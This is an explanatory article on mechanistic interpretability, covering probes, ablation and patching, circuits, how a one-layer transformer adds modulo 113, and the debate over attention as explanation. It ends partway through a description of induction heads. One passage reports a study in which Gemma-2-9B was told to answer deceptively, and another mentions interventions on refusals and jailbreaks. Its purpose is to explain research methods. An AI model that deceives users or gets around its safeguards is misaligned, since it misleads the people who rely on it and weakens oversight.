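# From weights to capabilities: what mechanistic interpretability and probing can and cannot show

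## What it would take to explain a capability from a model's weights

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is to follow. The model repeats this calculation to write answers, translate, add numbers and recall facts. A capability is an ability of this kind that holds up across many inputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain capabilities by examining the calculation inside the model. Researchers in this field have an advantage over people who study brains because, with access to a model's internals, they can record any number in the model, change it and run the same input again.

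A model's capabilities are hard to explain from its parameters partly because nobody writes down the rules for translating or adding. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, which then sets the parameters. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes the process. Developers start with random values for the parameters, which can number in the billions or even trillions, and have the model guess the next word in snippets of text trillions of times. After each guess, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely.

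### From tokens to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. That list is the starting state of the token's residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). With h for the residual stream and ℓ for the layer, the arithmetic is

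h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Both parts add to the stream without overwriting it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the final residual stream therefore equals the starting list plus the sum of everything the components added. This lets researchers measure what a single component contributed. The survey's equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. The contributions are not independent, though, because what a late component adds depends on what earlier ones added.

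Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention module contains several heads working in parallel, and each head multiplies the residual stream at every token by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. How much token t draws on an earlier token s depends on how well t's query matches s's key:

weighting of s for t = softmax(query of t · key of s / √d)

Here d is the length of the query, and softmax turns a set of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The table of all these weightings is the head's attention pattern. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the stream at t. In "The keys to the cabinet", a head could bring information about "keys" to the last token this way, where the model must predict "is" or "are".

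The MLP works on one token at a time and computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ typically maps the residual stream to a much longer list of values, the neurons. The nonlinear function σ is applied to each neuron separately, for instance replacing negative values with zero, and W₂ maps the result back to the stream's length. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

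### Why the weights are not an explanation

Weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights and a particular input. For example, the matrix W₁ is the same whether the model is given a French poem or a sum, but the list σ(W₁h + b₁) changes. A capability has to come from the weights, because only they persist from one input to the next, but researchers see it at work only in activations.

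Anyone with a copy of a model can print out its weights and activations. Quanta Magazine likens this to having a perfect map of someone's brain with an electrode on each neuron, and notes that the numbers are still not an explanation. Part of the difficulty is how many numbers there are. They also come without labels such as "addition" or "French grammar", so even a much smaller table would be puzzling. Training favours correct predictions, and nothing in the objective favours dividing the work in a way that a person could follow.

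A single entry of the residual stream need not mean anything. Barez and colleagues explain that the stream has no preferred set of axes. If its coordinates are rotated and the matrices that read from it and write to it are adjusted to match, the computation stays the same. An MLP's hidden layer does have preferred axes, because σ acts on each neuron separately. Yet many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. One possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them.

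Testing a model from outside does not show how it produces its answers either, because two models can give the same answers on a test while one relies on a general method and the other on a shortcut that fails on other inputs. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. In their assessment, as of November 2026, available methods leave many behaviours without a full explanation, work poorly when inputs differ from those in the original study, and are hard to apply to the largest models.

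### Four claims and the evidence for them

The claim "we know how the model does it" can mean several things, some much harder to establish than others. Suppose a model correctly continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are".

| Claim | What it means for the example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The property is decodable | The activations at "cabinet" reveal that the subject is plural | A probe |
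| The property is causally used | Changing that information turns "are" into "is" | Ablation or activation patching |
| The steps are known | Researchers can say which components detect the plural, carry it to "cabinet" and raise the score of "are", and how each does so | A circuit whose parts have been through such tests |
| The account predicts | It tells researchers in advance which new sentences the model will get wrong | A prediction test on new inputs |

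Published work does not always keep these apart. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort evidence by a causal hierarchy that runs from associations to the effects of interventions to counterfactuals about what would have happened in a particular case. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method had shown. Typically, a paper trains a probe and then reports that the model "encodes" a property. The estimate is uncertain because a language model did the main coding, under human oversight, and when the same model repeated the job from one fixed prompt, the share fell from 53.5% to 41.9%. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured wording, and that the result is no reason to distrust the findings themselves.

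### Probes, and a property that nothing uses

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. For an activation h, taken at a chosen layer and token, it computes

probability = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The term w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the products, b shifts the total, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers run the model on labelled examples, save the activations, and adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, leaving the model's weights unchanged. If the probe then does well on examples it has not seen, and controls rule out that it is picking up some other signal, the property is decodable.

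A network's activations can contain information that the network doesn't use. For example, a classifier of film reviews might have a pair of numbers, (x, y), as its last activation before the output layer. x is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, while y is +1 if the review is in French and −1 if it is in English. The output layer uses only x, and outputs sigmoid(3x) as the probability that the review is favourable.

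A probe for language with w = (0, 4) and b = 0 classifies every review correctly, giving sigmoid(4), about 0.98, for French reviews and sigmoid(−4), about 0.02, for English ones. For a favourable French review, with activation (1, 1), the network outputs sigmoid(3), about 0.95. Changing x to −1 lowers the output to about 0.05, but changing y to −1, 0 or 1,000 leaves it at 0.95. The review's language therefore has no effect on the network's answer, even though the probe can decode it perfectly.

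Real networks can also hold what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information from earlier processing, which no later computation uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), an early controlled test, compared models trained on tasks that required a grammatical property, such as tense or the number of the subject, with models trained on tasks that did not. Probes for the property scored about the same in both. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a high probe score shows that information is available, but not how much it shapes the activations.

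A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction in activation space. A probe's weight vector w is a candidate for such a direction. Barez and colleagues' definition requires a feature to be causally relevant as well as predictive, and a probe tests only prediction, so it cannot establish a feature on its own.

### Ablation and activation patching

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to interfere with it. Ablation removes a component or a direction and measures what changes in the output. Removing can mean setting an activation to zero, replacing it with its average, or subtracting only the part that lies along a probe's direction:

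h̃ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

With w = (0, 4), this turns (x, y) into (x, 0), and the film classifier answers as before.

The null result is conclusive in that toy case because we can see the whole network, but a large model may also store the same information elsewhere or produce the same answer through another pathway, so a null result there is inconclusive. After switching off one component, researchers have seen others take over its function, which Quanta Magazine describes as "emergent self-repair". A positive result also needs care, since a large enough disturbance will change almost any output.

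Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took both precautions in studying Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model with about nine billion parameters. They told the model to answer factual statements deceptively with "True" or "False", and used a probe for truth from earlier research. With a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, they ranked features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-200 lists shared only 22 features. Ablating features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, against 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. The model still gave valid answers throughout, so general damage does not explain the flips. The contrast was weaker, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when the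 team chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Features that ranked high only for the probe therefore had some effect, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features drove the answer.

In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy an activation from the first run into the second, and let the rest of the computation proceed. If the second output moves towards the first, the copied activation influences the answer. Unlike deletion, patching inserts a value the model produced itself.

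Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both patching and probes on a trained image model and found something close to the film classifier. They had trained a 12-layer transformer, which treats pieces of an image as tokens, to count from one to ten black squares and rectangles, and it did so without error. In the last layers, a probe on a token that contained an object could recover the total count with over 90% accuracy, but patching that token didn't change the answer.

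The middle layers showed the reverse. Huang and Chang ran the model on one image with objects A and B and another with only A. When they copied the activation of A from the first run into the second, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2, although A was present in both images. Yet probes could recover the count only weakly from those same tokens. A low probe score for some information therefore does not prove that a model ignores it. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images, but all of them were tested on a single trained model and a very simple task. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still drawing on the object tokens in the middle layers and has finished by the end, but they call this explanation preliminary.

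Patching can show that a component is enough to shift the output, but other components might shift it equally well. Joshi and colleagues therefore object to calling a successful patch "the" mechanism. They give the example of an intervention that makes a model refuse requests. This shows that intervening there changes refusals on the prompts tested, but not that the same would happen with a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards).

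### Circuits and predictions

A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out one identifiable computation. One way to find a candidate is to start at the output and work backwards, patching each connection in turn and discarding those that barely affect the result. The candidate must then pass two tests. Ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour, which shows that the circuit is necessary. Replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from a different input should preserve the behaviour, which shows that the circuit is sufficient. Few circuits are small and pass both tests cleanly. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

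A diagram of connected parts is also less than an explanation. It can show that head 5 feeds MLP 9 even if nobody knows what either computes. To claim that they know the steps, researchers need to say what each part computes from its inputs and why the next part can use the result. For large models, this is slow and takes a lot of computation. Most methods for finding circuits trace how a model produces a single token, and behaviours that unfold over many tokens remain hard to trace. One popular approach first trains a more readable stand-in for the model's MLPs, which can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with nine billion parameters.

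The hardest test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict what the model will do. Barez and colleagues propose measuring this by showing people an explanation, having them predict the model's behavior on inputs that weren't used to produce it, and subtracting the accuracy of people who had no explanation. If accuracy is 55% without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation adds 25 percentage points. Such studies are expensive, and an explanation that helps a specialist may be useless to anyone else. But the test can expose explanations that merely sound right, and it is most informative when the model makes mistakes, because people can't predict those just by knowing the correct answer.

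Even careful reverse engineering can produce an incomplete explanation. Barez and colleagues describe a case involving small networks trained on group operations, which are abstract mathematical rules for combining elements. In 2023, one team published an algorithm that it believed the networks had learned. In 2024, a second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third team showed that both explanations had gaps and offered a broader one that incorporated both.

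## How a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113

The best-known algorithm that researchers have read out of trained weights performs modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 50 + 80 is 17 instead of 130.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer only to add modulo 113. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and a 128-dimensional residual stream. It reads three tokens, a, b and "=", and scores each of the 113 possible answers. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. Each number is a separate token, so nothing in the input indicates that 51 comes after 50, and the model has to learn any order among the numbers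 during training.

### Addition as rotation

The trained network places the numbers on circles. For a frequency k, its embedding turns a into the pair

cos(2πka/113), sin(2πka/113)

These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and counting from 0 to 113 moves the point around it k times. The network uses five such circles, with frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sixth frequency appears in the embedding, but later parts of the network barely use it.

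Adding two numbers now means adding two angles. Writing w for 2πk/113, the school identities are

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

These formulas multiply something that depends on a by something that depends on b, whereas a weight matrix can only add up multiples of its inputs. Attention offers a way to multiply, because a head multiplies each token's value by a weighting that itself depends on the tokens. At "=", the weighting that a head puts on a is close to

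0.5 + α(cos wa − cos wb) + β(sin wa − sin wb)

with one frequency per head. The values contain sines and cosines too, so the head's output contains the products that the identities need. Two of the four heads work like this, and the other two apparently just amplify the five frequencies. The MLP does the rest of the combining, after which cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) are each available as a direction in the neurons' activations.

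One more identity gives the score for a candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output weights can hold them. The final score for c is roughly a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113) over the five frequencies.

Take a = 50 and b = 80. At c = 17, a+b−c is 113, which is a whole number of turns at any frequency, so every cosine equals 1. No other answer reaches 1 at any frequency. In principle a single frequency would therefore be enough to pick out 17, but the margin could be tiny. With k = 1, the neighbouring answer 18 gets about 0.998. With k = 35 it gets about −0.37. Each frequency has near misses of its own, though, and for k = 14 one of them is c = 9. Adding the network's five frequencies, here with equal weights for simplicity, separates the right answer from both:

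| Frequency k | c = 17 | c = 18 | c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.967 | 1.395 |

### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

Nanda and colleagues found the pattern in the weights. They multiplied together the two matrices that lead from the MLP neurons to the scores. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce the result almost exactly, leaving a remainder less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along each of these directions, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activations. A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the full table of about 1.4 million scores, one for every a, b and c.

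Ablation shows that the network depends on these directions. Loss here is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. Guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.73, and the trained network's loss is 0.00000024. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing, while keeping only those directions halved the original loss. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss. Removing all the other frequencies at once cut it by 70%, so they were adding only a little noise.

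The account is less complete for individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in sines and cosines of one frequency explains over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. But the team fitted these formulas to the activations rather than deriving them from each neuron's input weights.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four other frequencies each. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory of why the frequencies differ, for two-layer networks without attention. In this theory, each neuron's random starting weights determine which frequency becomes dominant in it. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that a single neuron trained alone on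 the task need not settle on one frequency.

### How the algorithm formed

The network showed grokking, a delayed jump from memorising to generalising. It soon got every training pair right but failed on most test pairs. Its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data, and from the outside this change looks sudden.

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to look for signs of change before test performance improved. "Restricted loss" measures the network's error when only those frequencies are kept, and "excluded loss" measures its error on the training pairs when they are removed. Until about pass 1,400, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was memorising. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while test performance stayed poor. The network was coming to rely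 on the circular algorithm even for pairs it had already memorised. Test loss dropped only in the last phase, which ended at about pass 14,000, as the network lost what it had memorised. The team attributes this to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights and so favours the solution that needs smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar rule, their networks did not grok on this task.

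So the algorithm formed gradually and well before the jump in test accuracy. But the two measures could not have predicted the jump, because calculating them requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. The one with ordinary attention used the algorithm above, which they named the Clock. In the other, they fixed all attention weightings at the same constant value, so attention could not multiply. That transformer learned to add with a different algorithm, which they named the Pizza.

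The Pizza also starts with numbers on a circle, but it takes the average of the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the circle's centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on, much as one might tell which slice a piece of pepperoni lies on. This needs absolute values, which MLP neurons produce easily, and no multiplication of a by b. For one frequency and a modulus p, the scores are

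Clock: cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

Pizza: |cos(πk(a−b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

The extra factor makes the Pizza algorithm's score for the right answer depend on how far apart a and b are. With p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer to 50 + 80 would score 0.67, and the right answer to 0 + 56 only 0.01. On a twelve-hour clock face, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, as do 2 and 8. Both midpoints fall on the centre, so the algorithm cannot distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Using several circles helps, and the constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle left and 91.4% with three.

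When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in that network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores. The Clock formula, which describes the wrong algorithm, still explained about 75%, so a fairly good fit is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

Which algorithm a network learns depends on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of ordinary and constant attention, and the networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks switched at a higher share. Many networks used neither algorithm. By the team's strict criterion, only about a third of the one-layer networks and around a tenth of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the team left largely unexplained.

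Researchers dispute whether Clock and Pizza are two different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both carry out the same abstract plan. When they reordered the numbers around each neuron's circle to cancel out its frequency, neurons from Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs looked alike. Each neuron responds when the answer lies in a certain group of numbers, and enough overlapping groups leave only one candidate. Similarly, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The team derived from this plan that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and found that it did across moduli of very different sizes. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025)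 proposes a similar view, in which Clock and Pizza are two routes through the same geometric map.

Both descriptions can be right at different levels of detail. The abstract plan covers more networks and predicts how many frequencies they need. But to predict that a network with one circle left will fail on numbers opposite each other, one has to know that it uses the Pizza algorithm.

### Several explanations of one network

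The Clock and Pizza algorithms usually appear in different networks, so a researcher can ask which one a given network uses. The problem is harder when several explanations fit the same network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X. The circuit through A alone reproduces this behaviour perfectly, and so does the circuit through B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't help. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 does rule out the circuit through B alone, because the network then outputs 1 and that circuit would output 0. The full description, with both routes, passes this test.

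In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched. To pass their causal test, changing a step of the algorithm and changing the matching activations always had to lead to the same output. Even so, 159 placements passed, including at least one for each algorithm.

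XOR has only four possible inputs, so behaviour alone does little to distinguish between explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of valid explanations, but enlarging the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They did not test modular addition, and they leave open whether the same holds for language models.

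Work from 2026 suggests that different circuits can sometimes produce the same behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under assumptions about superposition, that this is possible even for circuits with little overlap. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The results also depended on the ablation method. Setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their activations with ones from other inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) likewise found that different defensible choices in the analysis produced different circuits, and that these circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

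These results give two reasons to be cautious about the phrase "the mechanism". Networks trained on the same sums differ in how they do modular addition, and even for one network, other explanations might pass the same tests. Researchers can justify the phrase only once they have specified the level of detail and shown that rival explanations at that level fail. Nanda and colleagues' account is better supported than a bare circuit, because it links the weights to the scores by a formula, and because removing the five frequencies and removing everything else both had the effects the account implies. However, they did not list the possible rivals and rule them out.

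Explanations can also be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different quantities but predict the same experimental results. If explanations serve only to predict and control behaviour, several can be equally good. This defence works for inputs on which the explanations agree, but it is weaker for safety, where the worry is often about untested inputs, on which two explanations may make different predictions.

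### Proofs as a test of explanations

A mathematical guarantee would cover untested inputs too. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses explanations to produce one. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers write a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on the model's accuracy. Running the model on every input would also give a guarantee, but the number of runs grows exponentially with input length, since K numbers with v possible values each make v^K inputs. An explanation shortens the proof if it correctly identifies what can be ignored, while a wrong explanation weakens the guarantee or lengthens the proof. The method can therefore grade explanations without determining whether they are unique.

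The researchers tried using explanations of how a model works to prove guarantees about its performance. They tested this on one-layer transformers without MLPs that pick the largest of K numbers. Better understanding led to shorter proofs. The main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation always leaves small deviations that look like noise, and a proof has to assume that each one does as much harm as possible. These worst-case errors add up over many components and can make the guarantee useless even if the explanation is essentially right.

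### Splitting weights into parts

Parameter decomposition attempts something closer to what Nanda and colleagues did, but on models that nobody designed to be simple. It splits a model's weights into many pieces that add up to the original weights, so that the model needs only a few pieces for each input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the idea, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation it requires. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied it to a full language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters.

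In this method, each piece of a weight matrix reads from one direction in the activations and writes to one direction. A second network estimates which pieces are necessary for a given input. The others must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, and during training an optimiser searches for the combinations whose removal does the most harm. This rules out explanations in which two discarded pieces cancel each other out. It would not settle the example with A and B, because marking either route as necessary satisfies the rule.

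Bushnaq and colleagues split the model into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were used and about 205 were needed for a typical token. Many had a recognisable role, and the team could change the model's predictions about emotions by editing pieces by hand. But the selected pieces alone did not reproduce the model well. The loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off, which matches the original model after roughly 8–12% of its training. The decomposition also withstood only a limited search for harmful combinations. The model's predictions had shifted moderately after 20 search steps and did not resemble the original after 160. Some of what the method discards as unnecessary therefore still affects the model's predictions.

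### Training models to be readable

Researchers can train a less tangled model instead of untangling a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI's Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same loss.

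One circuit, which the team mapped in full, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark of either type, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Replacing all nodes outside the circuit with their averages left performance on the task nearly intact, while deleting the circuit's nodes ruined it.

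Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict the model's mistakes, which is a harder test. This circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The complete model did make that mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the opposite error.

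A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same capability. For a given total size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the capability of frontier models.

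A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined individual weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an identifiable role, far more than in Pythia-70m, a dense model of about 70 million parameters.

To learn about existing dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a four-layer dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, it became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second task, choosing between a colon and a new line.

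## What attention patterns show about learning from context

Language models can pick up a task from a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →", a model is likely to continue with "slow", although its weights have not changed since training. Attention must play some part in this, because no other component of a transformer moves information between tokens. Attention patterns are easy to draw, with a line from each token to every earlier one, thicker where the attention weight is larger. Such a drawing shows which tokens a head takes information from, but not what information it moves.

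### Where a head attends and what it copies

In terms of a head's four weight matrices, and with x(t) for the residual stream at token t, the earlier description of attention becomes

A(t,s) = softmax over s of [ W_Q x(t) · W_K x(s) / √d ]

output at t = sum over s of A(t,s) · W_O W_V x(s)

An attention head's query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine which tokens it attends to, meaning those with a large weight A(t,s). Its value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what it copies from them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyses these two operations separately because they use different weights.

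In small models, the split predicts mistakes. Suppose one head in a one-layer model helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Both "in" and "at" must attend to "keep", and what the head copies from "keep" must raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay". But the head copies the same thing whichever token is attending, so it also raises the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

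A drawing of the attention pattern shows A and leaves out what the head copies. Suppose that a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token of a sentence and 0.1 on "cat". After multiplication by W_V and W_O, the first token supplies the vector (0.02, 0) and "cat" supplies (0, 4). The head's output is

0.9 × (0.02, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 4) = (0.018, 0.4)

The drawing would have a thick line to the first token and a faint one to "cat", yet "cat" contributes about 22 times as much. The first token's weighting of 0.9 does have an indirect effect, because the weightings sum to 1 and it leaves less for "cat", which would have contributed (0, 3.6) with a weighting of 0.9. In this case, the thick line mainly shows that the head is doing little.

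Tokens that attract a lot of attention in this way are known as attention sinks. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) examined five open-weight models and found that the first token's value vector was usually only 5% to 30% as long as a typical one in the same head. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, had already proposed multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to. With this correction, they found that BERT, an early transformer, drew little on special tokens that earlier studies had reported as receiving much of its attention. The vector's direction matters too. According to *Contribution Weights* (2026), a sink's vector tends to point against those of the other tokens, so it can cancel part of what they contribute.

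Some attention sinks do affect the output. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studied models that process both images and text. In most of the models with sinks, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the output's length, and removing their contribution barely changed the output's direction. But in the Gemma-4 layers that can attend only to nearby tokens, the sinks had values of ordinary size, and removing their contribution changed the output's direction substantially.

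### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument about such drawings began before most of this was known, with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which studied an older design. In that design, a recurrent network read a text word by word in both directions, a single attention layer took a weighted average of the network's internal states, and an output layer classified the text. People commonly highlighted the words with the largest weights as the reasons for the classification.

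Jain and Wallace argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They ranked the words of each text by attention and by how sensitive the output was to each word. For film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.37 in a recurrent network and about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately before attention, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent layer caused the lower correlation, since its state at one word can contain information about all the others. A large attention weight on "was" might therefore bring in information about another word, such as "waste".

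Jain and Wallace also expected different weightings to give different predictions. For one hostile review, the network gave "waste" a large weighting and put the probability of a favourable review at 0.01. They found other weightings that emphasised "was" instead and gave the same 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weightings typically changed the output by only 0.006. One exception was detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, where a few words can be enough to determine the answer. In that task, changing the attention in positive cases did change the prediction.

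Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the substituted weightings. A trained network computes its weightings with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace chose new weightings separately for each text, with perhaps 179 numbers to adjust in a film review and only one output to preserve. Jain and Wallace did not show that any actual network would produce those weightings, and a second explanation does not make the first one false.

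Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests. They first forced attention to be equal across all words. This hardly reduced performance on two news datasets, so the networks did not need attention there and its weightings could not explain much. Next they retrained the networks from different random starting weights to see how much attention varies from that change alone, and found that it varied a lot for texts without signs of diabetes. In the third test, they trained a whole network, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. It often succeeded, and they conceded that this should worry anyone who treats attention as the only correct explanation of a decision.

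For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weightings were useful outside the network that produced them. They supplied the weightings to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. The F1 scores below combine missed cases and false alarms into one number, with 1 as perfect.

| Weightings supplied to the simpler network | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
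| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weightings had picked out words that matter for the task, while the adversary's mostly had not. On a fourth dataset, about anaemia, the two did equally well.

Much of the disagreement was about what "explanation" means. Alternatives are no objection to an explanation that only has to be plausible to a reader, but they are a real problem for one that has to be faithful to how the network reached its answer, as they were for the networks with dozens of valid circuits. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone should use attention to rank input words by importance when other methods exist for that purpose. Elhage and colleagues used attention differently, as one step in a mechanism whose other steps they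 could also check.

### How two heads continue a repeated pattern

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. In transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the score of "Dursley" at this point. They called them induction heads. In general, an induction head continues "A B … A" with "B", and it depends on a head in the layer before:

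1. At "Dursley", a head in the first layer attends to the token just before it and copies "Mrs" into the residual stream at "Dursley".
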